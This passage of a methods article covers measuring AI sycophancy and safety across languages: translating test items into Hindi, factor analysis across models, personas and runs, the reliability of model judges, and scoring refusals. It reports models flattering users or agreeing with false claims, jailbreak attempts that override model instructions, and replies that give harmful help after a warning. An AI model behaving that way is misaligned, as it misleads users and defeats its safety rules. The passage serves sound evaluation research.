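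The back-translation of the power-seeking item almost matches the original, but the Hindi has two problems. *Rasukh* means influence, but it often suggests the clout of somebody with the right connections. The model might decline the extra power in Hindi because the word makes it sound disreputable, and would then appear less power-seeking than in English. *Makan-malik* literally means "house owner", but in everyday Hindi it usually means a landlord. A back-translator who knows about American homeowners' associations will restore the intended meaning, but a model may interpret the Hindi as an association of landlords and respond with concern for their tenants.

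The nearest Indian equivalent of an American homeowners' association is a resident welfare association, commonly called an RWA. It looks after shared services but generally has weaker legal powers, so changing only the name could change how much power is at stake. The adapted version avoids this problem, and the word "influence", by stating the power directly: "After this, you will be able to approve the RWA's spending yourself."

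This creates a new difference, because now only the English sentence states that the model's influence will increase. A model that avoids anything described as influence would react only to the English. The solution is to decenter the item by changing the English to "After this, you will be able to approve the residents' association's spending yourself." Earlier results for the English item then no longer apply, and the tester has to check it again.

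### The Hindi version of Beacon

Sattigeri's Hindi sycophancy study has both a literal and an adapted translation. It extends Beacon, an English forced-choice test. The new test has 50 items: 15 on facts, 15 on opinions and 20 asking for advice. Claude Opus drafted the prompts, and two people edited them. One bilingual person produced the literal Hindi version.

The table shows how many of the 50 items each of the four models, all small and open-weight, answered sycophantically.

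| Model | English | Literal Hindi | Adapted Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-Coder 7B | 0 (0%) | 1 (2%) | 8 (16%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2 (4%) | not tested | 9 (18%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 (8%) | not tested | 10 (20%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 (4%) | not tested | 8 (16%) |

The study's headline figure for Llama 3 in Hindi is 21.7%, which is impossible with 50 items. Its counts for the three categories add up to 10, or 20%, and its significance test is also consistent with 20%. Correcting the figure does not change the overall range of 12 to 16 points.

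In three of the models, the gap was largest for advice. Mistral, for example, gave sycophantic answers to none of the 20 English advice items but to five of the adapted Hindi ones. But in Llama 3, advice had the smallest gap of the three categories.

Sattigeri attributes 2 points of Qwen's gap to language and 14 to cultural adaptation, but this split rests on very few items. The English and literal Hindi scores differ by one item, and the literal and adapted Hindi scores differ by seven. Qwen 2.5-Coder is also an unusual choice for this comparison, since its developers specialized it for programming.

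The ten items that Sattigeri prints in all three versions raise a more serious problem. The English items are already about Indian subjects such as cricket, astrology and homeopathy, so the adaptation rarely had to change the content and mostly changed the formality and wording. In four of the ten, the English user says "I believe". The literal version uses *mujhe lagta hai*, which is closer to "I think" or "it seems to me", and the adapted version uses a firmer phrase such as *mera manna hai*, "I believe".

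For those items, the adapted version is arguably the more accurate translation, and the literal one makes the user sound less certain. If the same is true of the other 40 items, part of the 14 points could come from asking a properly translated question in Hindi, and it would be wrong to attribute that part to culture. Systematic back-translation might have caught the shift from "I believe" to "I think", but Sattigeri made only spot checks.

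Some adapted items barely differ from the literal ones. In an item about using a phone while driving, the only change is the word for "main" in one of the replies. The effect may therefore come from a small part of the test, and item-by-item results would show which part.

Several items also have faults that translation could not fix. In one, the user correctly says India has 28 states, and the supposedly sycophantic reply is that it has "only 28 states". The preferred reply gives the same number and also mentions the eight union territories. Another item gives hockey as the correct answer to a question about India's national sport, although the Indian government has said it has not designated one. In all ten examples the sycophantic reply is option B, so a model's preference for one position could affect the scores if the test kept that order.

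To check the quality of the items, Sattigeri reports figures of 78% to 84% for how consistently human annotators identified the better reply. Each figure is exactly 100% minus the corresponding model's sycophancy rate in Hindi, so the figures do not appear to be a separate measurement of human judgment and offer little reassurance about the items.

The study still gives a good reason to test more than one Hindi version, since two versions by people trying to preserve the meaning produced very different scores. To help explain why, the tester could add a fourth version that copies the wording changes into English, for example by making the English user equally formal and firm. If Qwen's score also rose to about 16% in English, the wording would explain the gap, but if it stayed near zero, the wording would matter only in Hindi.

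### Translating thousands of prompts

Most multilingual safety tests have too many items to give each one this much attention. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and related bodies translated over 6,000 prompts from existing English-language datasets into nine languages, including Japanese, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results.

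Written rules required the translators to leave computer code, ciphers, numerals and people's names unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they knew the official term in their language. These rules make the versions consistent but can also make them less natural. Vij and colleagues note that leaving English names in translated prompts mixes two languages and can make the safety test less effective.

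They concluded that literal translation is not enough and that prompts should be adapted to each language and culture, including names, places and literary references. The exercise did not compare literal with adapted prompts, so this conclusion rests on their experience of doing the work. Some of their examples are persuasive. Machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin, and the Canadian team had to edit it heavily. The team also had to choose a variety of Cantonese, and used the Hong Kong variety in traditional characters.

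Even a correct translation could leave an item invalid. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped the user would have done nothing wrong there. A back-translation would not have revealed this problem, because the translation was accurate.

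The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took a similar view in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Forum advised developers to adapt tests as well as translate them, and not to rely solely on machine-translated English benchmarks. It warned of "translationese", the unnatural language of translated text, and of gradual changes in meaning. It also pointed out that translated tests can miss harms that have no English counterpart, which is a reason to have native speakers write new tests.

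This advice concerns dangerous capabilities, where developers mainly want to know whether a model can give serious help to an attacker in any language. They can learn this from a Hindi test that has no English equivalent, but such a test isn't enough to compare tendencies across languages. If Hindi speakers write 200 entirely new sycophancy items and a model agrees with 45% of them, we learn something about its behavior in Hindi, but we can't compare that figure with 30% on an English test, because the Hindi claims might be harder to recognize as false.

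### Choosing between literal and adapted items

The choice depends on what the developer wants to know. If they want to know how often a model will flatter people in India, the test items should resemble what those people write, even if some have no English equivalent. A developer studying whether the prompt language changes a model's behavior should instead match the two versions in everything else that could affect the answer, such as the user's certainty and how hard the claim is to check. A literal translation may match less well than an adapted one, as with the Hindi word for "influence". But each change in content adds another possible explanation for a difference in scores.

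A tester can limit this problem by marking which items needed a change of content and analyzing them separately. Suppose that in the invented 200-claim test, 150 claims needed only careful translation and 50 needed adaptation. If the model's rate of agreement is 5 points higher in Hindi than in English on the translated claims and 45 points higher on the adapted ones, the overall gap is (150 × 5 + 50 × 45) / 200 = 15 points, and the adapted claims account for three quarters of it. Before concluding that the model is much more deferential in Hindi, the tester should make the same changes to the English versions of those 50 claims and run them again.

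## Choosing what counts as a respondent

Psychologists compare translated tests using factor analysis and tests for differential item functioning. These methods need many respondents, because psychologists developed them for samples of hundreds of people, with one row of data per person. A tester who wants to know whether a particular model is more deferential in Hindi has only one respondent in this sense.

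The tester can get more rows by testing many models, giving one model many personas (descriptions of a character to play), or running one model many times. The software can analyze any of these tables, but the rows differ for different reasons in each, so the results of the factor analysis mean something different.

### An invented example with two items

Suppose a judge rates deference from 0 to 10 on two items. In item 1, a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In item 2, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Each cell shows a respondent's scores on items 1 and 2.

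| Row | Four different models (A–D) | Model B with four personas | Four runs of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 4, 3 |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 4, 5 |
| Correlation between items | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 |

Across the four models, the two items are almost perfectly correlated. Models that yield on facts also praise bad plans, so a factor analysis would find a factor we might reasonably call deference. This factor describes how the models differ from one another, perhaps because their developers trained them differently.

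Model B's runs average 4 on both items, the same as in the first column, but they scatter randomly around that average. A factor analysis would find no common factor, but model B could still have a stable tendency to defer. A model that scored exactly 4 every time would be as stable as possible, and its scores would have no variation to analyze.

The correlation across personas depends on which personas the writer includes. Suppose these four range from a blunt critic to an eager salesperson. The writer then adds a pedantic flatterer, who corrects facts but praises every plan (2, 8), and a careless critic, who accepts any factual claim but criticizes plans harshly (8, 2). The correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.10, although the model is the same.

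Real results can also depend on what counts as a respondent. Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores for intention to avoid bias with how stereotyped their word associations were. Within a model, higher scores went with more stereotyped associations (a standardized slope of −0.63), but across the 11 models the two were almost unrelated (−0.03). Much of the within-model pattern came from a difference between two versions of the questionnaire, so it also depended on what the researchers had chosen to vary.

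### Different models

A sample of different models is the closest equivalent to a sample of people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion and values to 50 models. A single component, a weighted combination of the questionnaire scores, accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. Models at one end of this component agreed more readily with statements about inner experience and less readily with socially desirable ones.

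None of the 45 questionnaires was designed to measure this combination. Models may really differ in this way, but that wouldn't show that one model moves along the same dimension when a user switches from English to Hindi. Similarly, finding a deference factor across 50 models would support using the test to compare models, but using it to compare one model's answers in two languages would require a further assumption.

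There are also few models compared with the items in a typical test. Plisiecki and colleagues had 1,354 usable items but only 50 respondents. They used factor analysis on a questionnaire only if the models that had answered every item outnumbered the items. Otherwise they used principal component analysis, a simpler method. On a questionnaire about coping with stress, only two of the 50 models gave a valid answer to every item. Missing answers could be a bigger problem in a multilingual test, since weaker models may fail more often in Hindi. If the tester drops those models from the Hindi data alone, the two languages no longer have the same respondents.

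### One model with many personas

Testers can use personas to generate as many rows of data as they want, and the differences between personas are repeatable. When Kocielnik and colleagues varied only technical settings and general instructions, a model's score on openness, one of the Big Five traits, in one session was unrelated to its score in another session with the same settings (a correlation of 0.01). With personas, the correlation was 0.61. This consistency came from the personas in the prompt.

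The most detailed evidence on how personas affect factor structure comes from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They collected 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 items about attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. They then gave 37 models profiles of 100 of these employees, each containing 11 facts such as age, education, sector and whether the person was a manager. Each model answered the questionnaire in the role of each employee, without seeing that employee's answers.

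The simulated employees' answers were too consistent across subscales. Most of the 12 subscales measure related but distinct things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. In the human data, 33% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too closely related to pass a standard test of distinctness, compared with an average of 67% in the models' data. The paper suggests that a model may reduce a profile to one general trait, such as "hardworking", and answer every question accordingly, but it does not test this explanation.

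*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with revised scoring, measured the same problem in 47 models that write out their answers. The average correlation between items was 0.36 for the median model and 0.22 for people. The largest component accounted for 49% of the variance in models and 28% in people. A tester who saw only the models' data might conclude that the questionnaire measured one strong trait.

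Even with personas, all 30 models for which the factor analysis produced a usable solution matched the human factors better than chance on the performance questionnaire. On the engagement questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models did not, even though some of them had a congruence of about 0.85, which researchers normally consider fair. Chance congruence on that questionnaire, estimated by shuffling the item labels, was already 0.76 on average.

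The profiles also contained very little of what makes people answer differently. In the follow-up, a statistical model given a person's profile predicted their answers only 1.0% better than one that used the answer frequencies of other employees. A language model given only the profile has to leave out the rest of the human variation or invent it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) similarly concludes that language models answer much closer to what we would expect from a profile than real people with that profile do.

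This gives the person who selects the profiles a lot of control over the data. In the Lithuanian audit, switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, while switching the gender moved them by only 0.06. A sample with equal numbers of managers and non-managers would therefore vary more than one made up mostly of non-managers. The effect of a profile may be concentrated in a few items. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that personas barely changed most answers to a values survey but strongly distorted a small subset.

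Researchers can get a more human-like structure by building it into the simulated respondents. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) conditions a model on trait scores drawn from the correlations between traits in people. The simulated respondents reproduced the human Big Five factors fairly well, with an average congruence of about 0.85, even on items outside the training data. This may be useful for simulating a survey, but the correlations between the traits came from the human data, so they aren't evidence of how the model's own tendencies are organized.

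Another problem with using personas in a sycophancy test is that most users talk to the model without assigning it one. The tester would also have to translate the personas. If the Hindi word for "manager" suggested a more authoritarian person than the English word, the two groups of respondents would differ before answering any items.

### Repeated runs of one model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the tester puts each item in a separate conversation, the randomness in one answer can't affect another, and the items should be uncorrelated across runs whatever they measure. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, the items may correlate because the model keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

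Some models' answers hardly vary without a profile. The follow-up to the Lithuanian audit included "decision models", which return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Without a profile, the deterministic ones gave the same 68 answers to all 100 requests, so correlations can't be calculated. Another model, Jev 1.13, gave 99 different sets of answers, but the variation was about 2% of what the profiles produced.

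Repeated runs still help us estimate a model's average. If a model agrees with a false claim in 12 of 20 runs, we know much more about its tendency on that claim than we would from a single answer. But running each of 200 claims 20 times still tests only 200 claims. The extra runs reduce the noise in the answers without making the claims more representative of what users say.

### The same models answer in both languages

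A model can answer in several languages, so the English and Hindi groups in a comparison usually contain the same respondents, whereas psychologists comparing Germans with Japanese test different people in each group. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), for example, gave translated ability tests to the same set of about 100 models in every language. Such data resemble those from one group of people who take a test twice, so the analysis should be paired, comparing each model with itself.

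Suppose 50 models take a sycophancy test and agree with false claims 5 percentage points more often in Hindi on average. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in each language. If the two sets of scores were independent, the variance of the difference between the averages would be 20²/50 + 20²/50 = 16, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 5-point difference would look inconclusive.

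But models that are deferential in English are probably deferential in Hindi too. If the correlation between their scores is 0.9, the variance of the difference within a model is 20² + 20² − 2 × 0.9 × 20 × 20 = 80. Dividing by 50 gives 1.6, and the margin of error shrinks to about 2.5 points. The 5-point difference is now clear, although the translation could still have caused it.

The items are paired as well, which can reduce the margin of error even with a single model. In the invented test of 200 claims, the model agreed with 60 in English and 90 in Hindi. Suppose it agreed with 50 claims in both languages, 10 only in English and 40 only in Hindi. The difference is still 15 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points instead of 9, because the 50 claims the model agreed with in both languages do not contribute to the difference.

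The Lithuanian audit made a paired comparison of this kind, using the same models and 30 of the same profiles in Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, about five times the 0.05-point difference between two repeats in the same language. The profiles, items and answer labels all changed language together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

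Factor analysis needs a similar adjustment. The standard version for several groups assumes the groups are independent, so entering 50 models once in English and once in Hindi treats them as 100 separate respondents. The tester can instead give each model one row, with its English and Hindi answers in separate columns, and allow the two versions of an item to be related. The drawback is that a 20-item test then has 40 columns but only 50 rows.

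### How many respondents there really are

Even 100 rows may be too few. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to test measurement invariance with their 100 profiles per model, but the factor models often failed to converge on a stable solution. Items that get the same answer from every respondent add to the problem. In the follow-up, two of the decision models had 13 such items each.

If each run of each model counts as a respondent, 10 models with 100 runs each give 1,000 rows, but the rows are not independent because runs of the same model resemble each other. A standard formula for the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of rows, *m* is the number of runs per model and *ρ* is the share of the variance that lies between models. If *ρ* is 0.9, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 11, which is only slightly more than the number of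 models.

Researchers can account for this dependence in the analysis. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) uses a mixed-effects model, which gives each language model, temperature setting and prompt its own baseline. Kocielnik and colleagues also calculated some of their margins of error by resampling whole models instead of individual answers. Both methods can keep the tester from treating 1,000 rows as 1,000 independent observations, but neither adds new respondents.

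Different models may not be independent either, because developers build new versions from old ones and train on much of the same text. One of the decision models in the Lithuanian follow-up, Decider v1.1 27B, gave almost the same answers as its predecessor, Decider v1 27B, so counting both as separate respondents adds hardly any information.

Models from the same developer are not reliably near-duplicates, and models from competing companies may give similar answers. In the Lithuanian audit, pairs of models from the same developer had an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.73 for pairs from different developers. On the main component in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, where scores ran from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3.

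A tester should therefore compare the models' answers and report which models are nearly identical, along with each model's exact version and, where known, the model it was built from. Suppose 30 of 60 models are versions of one very deferential open-weight model. The items may then correlate mainly because those 30 differ from the rest. The tester can check this by repeating the analysis with one model from each family, although the smaller sample will make the result less certain.

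## Scoring answers in each language

Even when the items match well, scoring the replies can work differently in each language. In the invented 200-claim test, a judge that misread 30 polite Hindi rejections as agreement produced the whole 15-point gap. How testers treat refusals can also create a gap, and so can scoring fixed replies by their probability.

### Judges and human reviewers in ten languages

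The government institutes that translated over 6,000 safety prompts also compared a model's judgments with those of human reviewers. Vij and colleagues gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in English and nine other languages. A third model labelled whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and then people labelled the same replies. The judging model's labels differed from the reviewers' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In English and three other languages, they differed in 5% or less.

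These figures don't rank the languages cleanly, because the Cantonese and Farsi sets had no jailbreaking prompts. Those prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them.

The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The judge often accepted these replies because of the warning. Refusals could also be hard to identify, since in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi the models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would seem impolite. Farsi replies often started with an explanation, or suggested a legal alternative without ever stating a refusal. The judge missed even explicit Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. In French, it agreed with the reviewers about acceptability in 97% of cases but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three datasets.

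The Japanese team published its full counts for 400 replies from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to reviewers | 152 (38%) | 224 (56%) |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 (17%) | 150 (38%) |
| Unacceptable replies according to reviewers | 81 (20%) | 30 (8%) |
| Unacceptable replies according to the judge | 41 (10%) | 11 (3%) |

The reviewers confirmed every refusal and every unacceptable reply that the judge reported, but they also found many that it had missed. A tester who relied on the judge would think that Model 1 refuses in Japanese less than half as often as it does. The judge may be even less accurate than the table suggests, because the reviewers could see its verdicts and may have been influenced by them.

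Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their main safety results. Averaged over the languages, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their scores in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. They were weakest against jailbreaking. The Japanese team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. Each result comes from a single run. The gaps between languages are about as large as the disagreements between the judge and the reviewers, so using the judge's labels alone could have hidden some gaps or created new ones.

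### Giving a judge the same answer in 25 languages

In the institutes' exercise, the replies differed between languages, so it is hard to separate the judge's inconsistency from differences in the replies. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, kept the content the same by using five existing datasets with parallel translations, covering 25 languages and tasks such as question answering and summarization. Five models, including GPT-4o, judged the reference answers. These were all correct, so a perfect judge would have approved every one in every language.

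Fu and Liu treated a judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values they list average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German. One judge's agreement with its own English verdicts was close to zero for mathematics answers in Telugu.

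But kappa can make a judge look less consistent than it is. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers in the question-answering task, with a kappa of only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", verdicts in two languages will agree about 95% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 96% agreement. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts in two languages matched only about 79% of the time. The study also contains no wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often a judge approves a bad reply, which was the main problem in the institutes' exercise.

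Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32, while a more detailed grading guide did not help. Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote of three open-weight judges. On yes/no verdicts for question answering, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the worst judge and 0.36 for the best. Voting is therefore safer for a tester who doesn't know which judge is bad, but it may not beat a good judge used alone.

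All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. Testers still have to check this in each language, which many researchers don't do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges in several languages or in languages with little digital text. Eight did not check the judge against anything. Another 23 compared it with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, where judges are least likely to have trouble. For example, one of these papers built a judge for five languages and tested it against human ratings only in English.

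### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies that it labels sycophantic, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it labels not sycophantic. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 20% of its replies in both English and Hindi, but the judge is less accurate in Hindi.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
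| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Sycophantic replies that the judge catches | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% | 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% |
| Other replies that it wrongly counts | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% |
| Reported rate | 22% | 28% |

The 6-point gap comes entirely from the judge. The gap's size and direction also depend on how often the model is actually sycophantic. If the model were sycophantic 60% of the time in both languages, the same judge would label 56% of the English answers and 54% of the Hindi answers sycophantic, so the model would appear slightly less sycophantic in Hindi.

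If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can undo the distortion with a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English this gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%. For Hindi it gives (0.28 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%.

To estimate the error rates, the tester needs people to label a sample of the replies in each language. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that results. Write *θ* for the true rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. If the judge has scored so many replies that chance variation in the reported rate is negligible, the variance of the corrected rate is

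[(1 − *θ*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

where *m*₁ is the number of labelled replies that are sycophantic and *m*₀ is the number that are not. In a random sample, about 20% of the replies will be sycophantic. To get a margin of error of 5 points, the tester needs about 120 labelled replies in English and about 490 in Hindi. Even then, the margin for the difference between the two languages is about 7 points, which is larger than the false gap that the correction removes.

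For Hindi, the judge isn't worth using here. Without it, people could label a random sample of about 250 Hindi replies and get the same 5-point margin. In the 200-claim test, they could label all 200 replies. A judge saves human labor only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

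The correction can produce impossible rates when the human-labeled sample is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film dataset with only three human labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Measuring the judge's error rates only in English and using them for every language saves labels, but it can widen a false gap between languages. In the example, the Hindi figure would fall from 28% to (0.28 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 27% and the English figure from 22% to 20%, so the false gap would grow from 6 points to 7.

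A judge's error rate can also differ between models in the same language. In the institutes' Japanese data, the judge caught 44% of Model 1's refusals and 67% of Model 2's. Correcting Model 2's score with Model 1's rate would raise its refusal rate from 38% to 85%, but the reviewers counted 56%.

Fiedler (2026) studied this problem by comparing models in English in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, because the correction divides by this number, which is 0 for a judge that is no better than guessing. A tester comparing languages should report it for each language as well.

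Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled average and adjusts it by comparing the judge's rate on the full test with its rate on the labelled sample. When the judge is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight. On the biology questions it at least put the right model ahead, though by about 15 points. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when sycophantic replies are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI++ therefore seems the better choice for a random sample of the model's own replies in each language, and the older formula for a sample to which the tester has added sycophantic replies.

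Both methods rely on human labels being correct, but people in different countries may not apply the same standard. In the institutes' exercise, an English and a French reviewer disagreed about whether similar replies on disabling copyright protection were detailed enough to act on. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw a reply again. If the Hindi reviewers are stricter about flattery than the English ones, the correction will reproduce that difference. The tester can reduce this risk by having the same bilingual people label replies in both languages, without showing them the judge's verdicts.

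### Judging the original reply or an English translation

The tester can give the judge the Hindi reply or translate it into English first. Translation lets the judge work in English, where judges are usually most reliable, and puts every reply in the same language. But it also adds another source of error, which affects only the non-English replies.

A translation can hide problems in the original. In one of the institutes' examples, a model was asked in Telugu about a person's parentage, and the reviewers found its answer incomprehensible. The report's "estimated translation" reads like a slightly odd biography of a film star, so a judge that saw only the English might treat it as a normal answer.

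Translating replies into English may also not help a judge recognize indirect refusals. If a Farsi reply declines by suggesting something legal instead, a faithful English version will do the same, and a judge that looks for "I can't help with that" will still miss it. A freer translation might add an explicit refusal, but then the translator, rather than the judge, has decided that the reply is a refusal.

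Judging an answer in its original language preserves its tone and forms of address, but the judge has to understand them. The verdict may also depend on details unrelated to the tendency. Vij and colleagues describe a judge that reached different verdicts on two versions of a story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The hero was called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

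To choose between the two methods, the tester can score the same Hindi replies from the human-labelled sample both ways and compare sensitivity and specificity. The tester can also translate some labelled English replies into Hindi and judge both versions. Bilingual reviewers should first confirm that the translations are as sycophantic as the originals. If the verdict still changes, the cause is the judge and not the model under test. The language of the judge's instructions is a separate choice. Fu and Liu, for example, wrote the instructions in English but left the answers in their original languages.

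### Refusals and unusable answers

Some replies don't fit the scoring scheme. The model may decline to answer, write nonsense, or respond in the wrong language. If such replies are more common in Hindi than in English, the rule for handling them affects the comparison.

Suppose that in the English version of the 200-claim test, the model agrees with 60 claims and rejects 140. In Hindi, it agrees with 60, rejects 100, and neither agrees with nor rejects the other 40.

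| Treatment of the 40 replies | Hindi rate | Gap from English |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60/160 = 37.5% | +7.5 points |
| Count them as not agreeing | 60/200 = 30% | 0 |
| Count them as agreeing | 100/200 = 50% | +20 points |
| Estimate them from similar claims | 81/200 = 40.5% | +10.5 points |

If the tester drops replies, the remaining claims may not be typical, since the model may have failed on the hardest ones. Dropping the same 40 claims from the English results makes the comparison fairer but limits it to claims that the model can handle in Hindi.

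The estimate in the last row uses a simple form of modelling. Suppose 30 of the 40 unusable replies concern medicine, where the model agrees with 60% of the claims it does answer, and the other ten concern subjects where it agrees with 30%. We would then expect 18 + 3 = 21 more agreements, for a total of 81. This assumes that the missing replies would have resembled the others on the same subject. The estimate would be too high if, for example, the model tends to decline when it would otherwise have contradicted the user.

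A refusal belongs in the results because the model could have answered but didn't. If the developer wants to know how often the model confirms users' false claims, a refusal counts as not agreeing. The tester should still report refusals separately, because a model that refuses 20% of the time behaves differently from one that corrects the user instead.

A garbled answer is a failure of ability, and scoring it as good behavior can make a weak model look safe. In one French test, a model had instructions to avoid discussing technical subjects such as space travel in depth. The user then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and its reply counted as acceptable only because of that mistake. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases that didn't fit, and recommended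 more detailed labels in future.

Replies in the wrong language were common. One of the two models answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time. In one of the Japanese tests, 62% of a model's replies were in English. Leaving such replies out would misrepresent what a Japanese user would experience, but a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves when writing Japanese should also report the results without them.

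A program that extracts answers can create missing data too. If the program looks for the letter "A" or "B" and the model writes the option in Devanagari script, it may discard a clear answer. The tester should read a sample of the discarded replies in each language before deciding how to treat the rest.

### Scoring fixed replies by probability

A forced-choice test that compares the probabilities of two fixed replies needs no judge and produces no refusals. The usual score for a reply *y*, made up of *N* tokens *t*₁ to *t*_N, after a prompt *x* is

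*S*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × [log *P*(*t*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log *P*(*t*_N | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*_{N−1})]

A reply's score is the average log probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, given the text before it. Scores are negative, and the rule selects the reply with the score closer to zero. Shah and colleagues used this rule to measure sycophancy in 38 languages.

Without the division by *N*, shorter replies would have an advantage, because each extra token makes the total more negative. But dividing by *N* makes the result depend on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts each reply. Suppose that in each of two languages, the validating reply has a total of −12 and the disagreeing reply a total of −15.

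| | Validating reply | Disagreeing reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | −12 / 6 tokens = −2.00 | −15 / 10 tokens = −1.50 | Disagreeing |
| Language B | −12 / 12 tokens = −1.00 | −15 / 14 tokens = −1.07 | Validating |

In both languages, the model assigns the whole validating reply about 20 times the probability of the other reply. The item counts as sycophantic in language B but not in language A, and the only difference is the tokenization.

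*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that tokenizers generally split languages that are rare in the training text into more, shorter tokens. This doesn't change the winner if both replies lengthen by the same factor. If language B needed exactly twice as many tokens as language A for both replies, the averages would be −1.00 and −0.75, and the disagreeing reply would still win. But the winner can change when the tokenizer splits one reply more finely than the other, for example because that reply contains rarer words.

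Averaging can also overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared two-token singular verbs with one-token plural forms. After the early stages of training, the two-token verbs always had the higher average, even when they were ungrammatical in the sentence.

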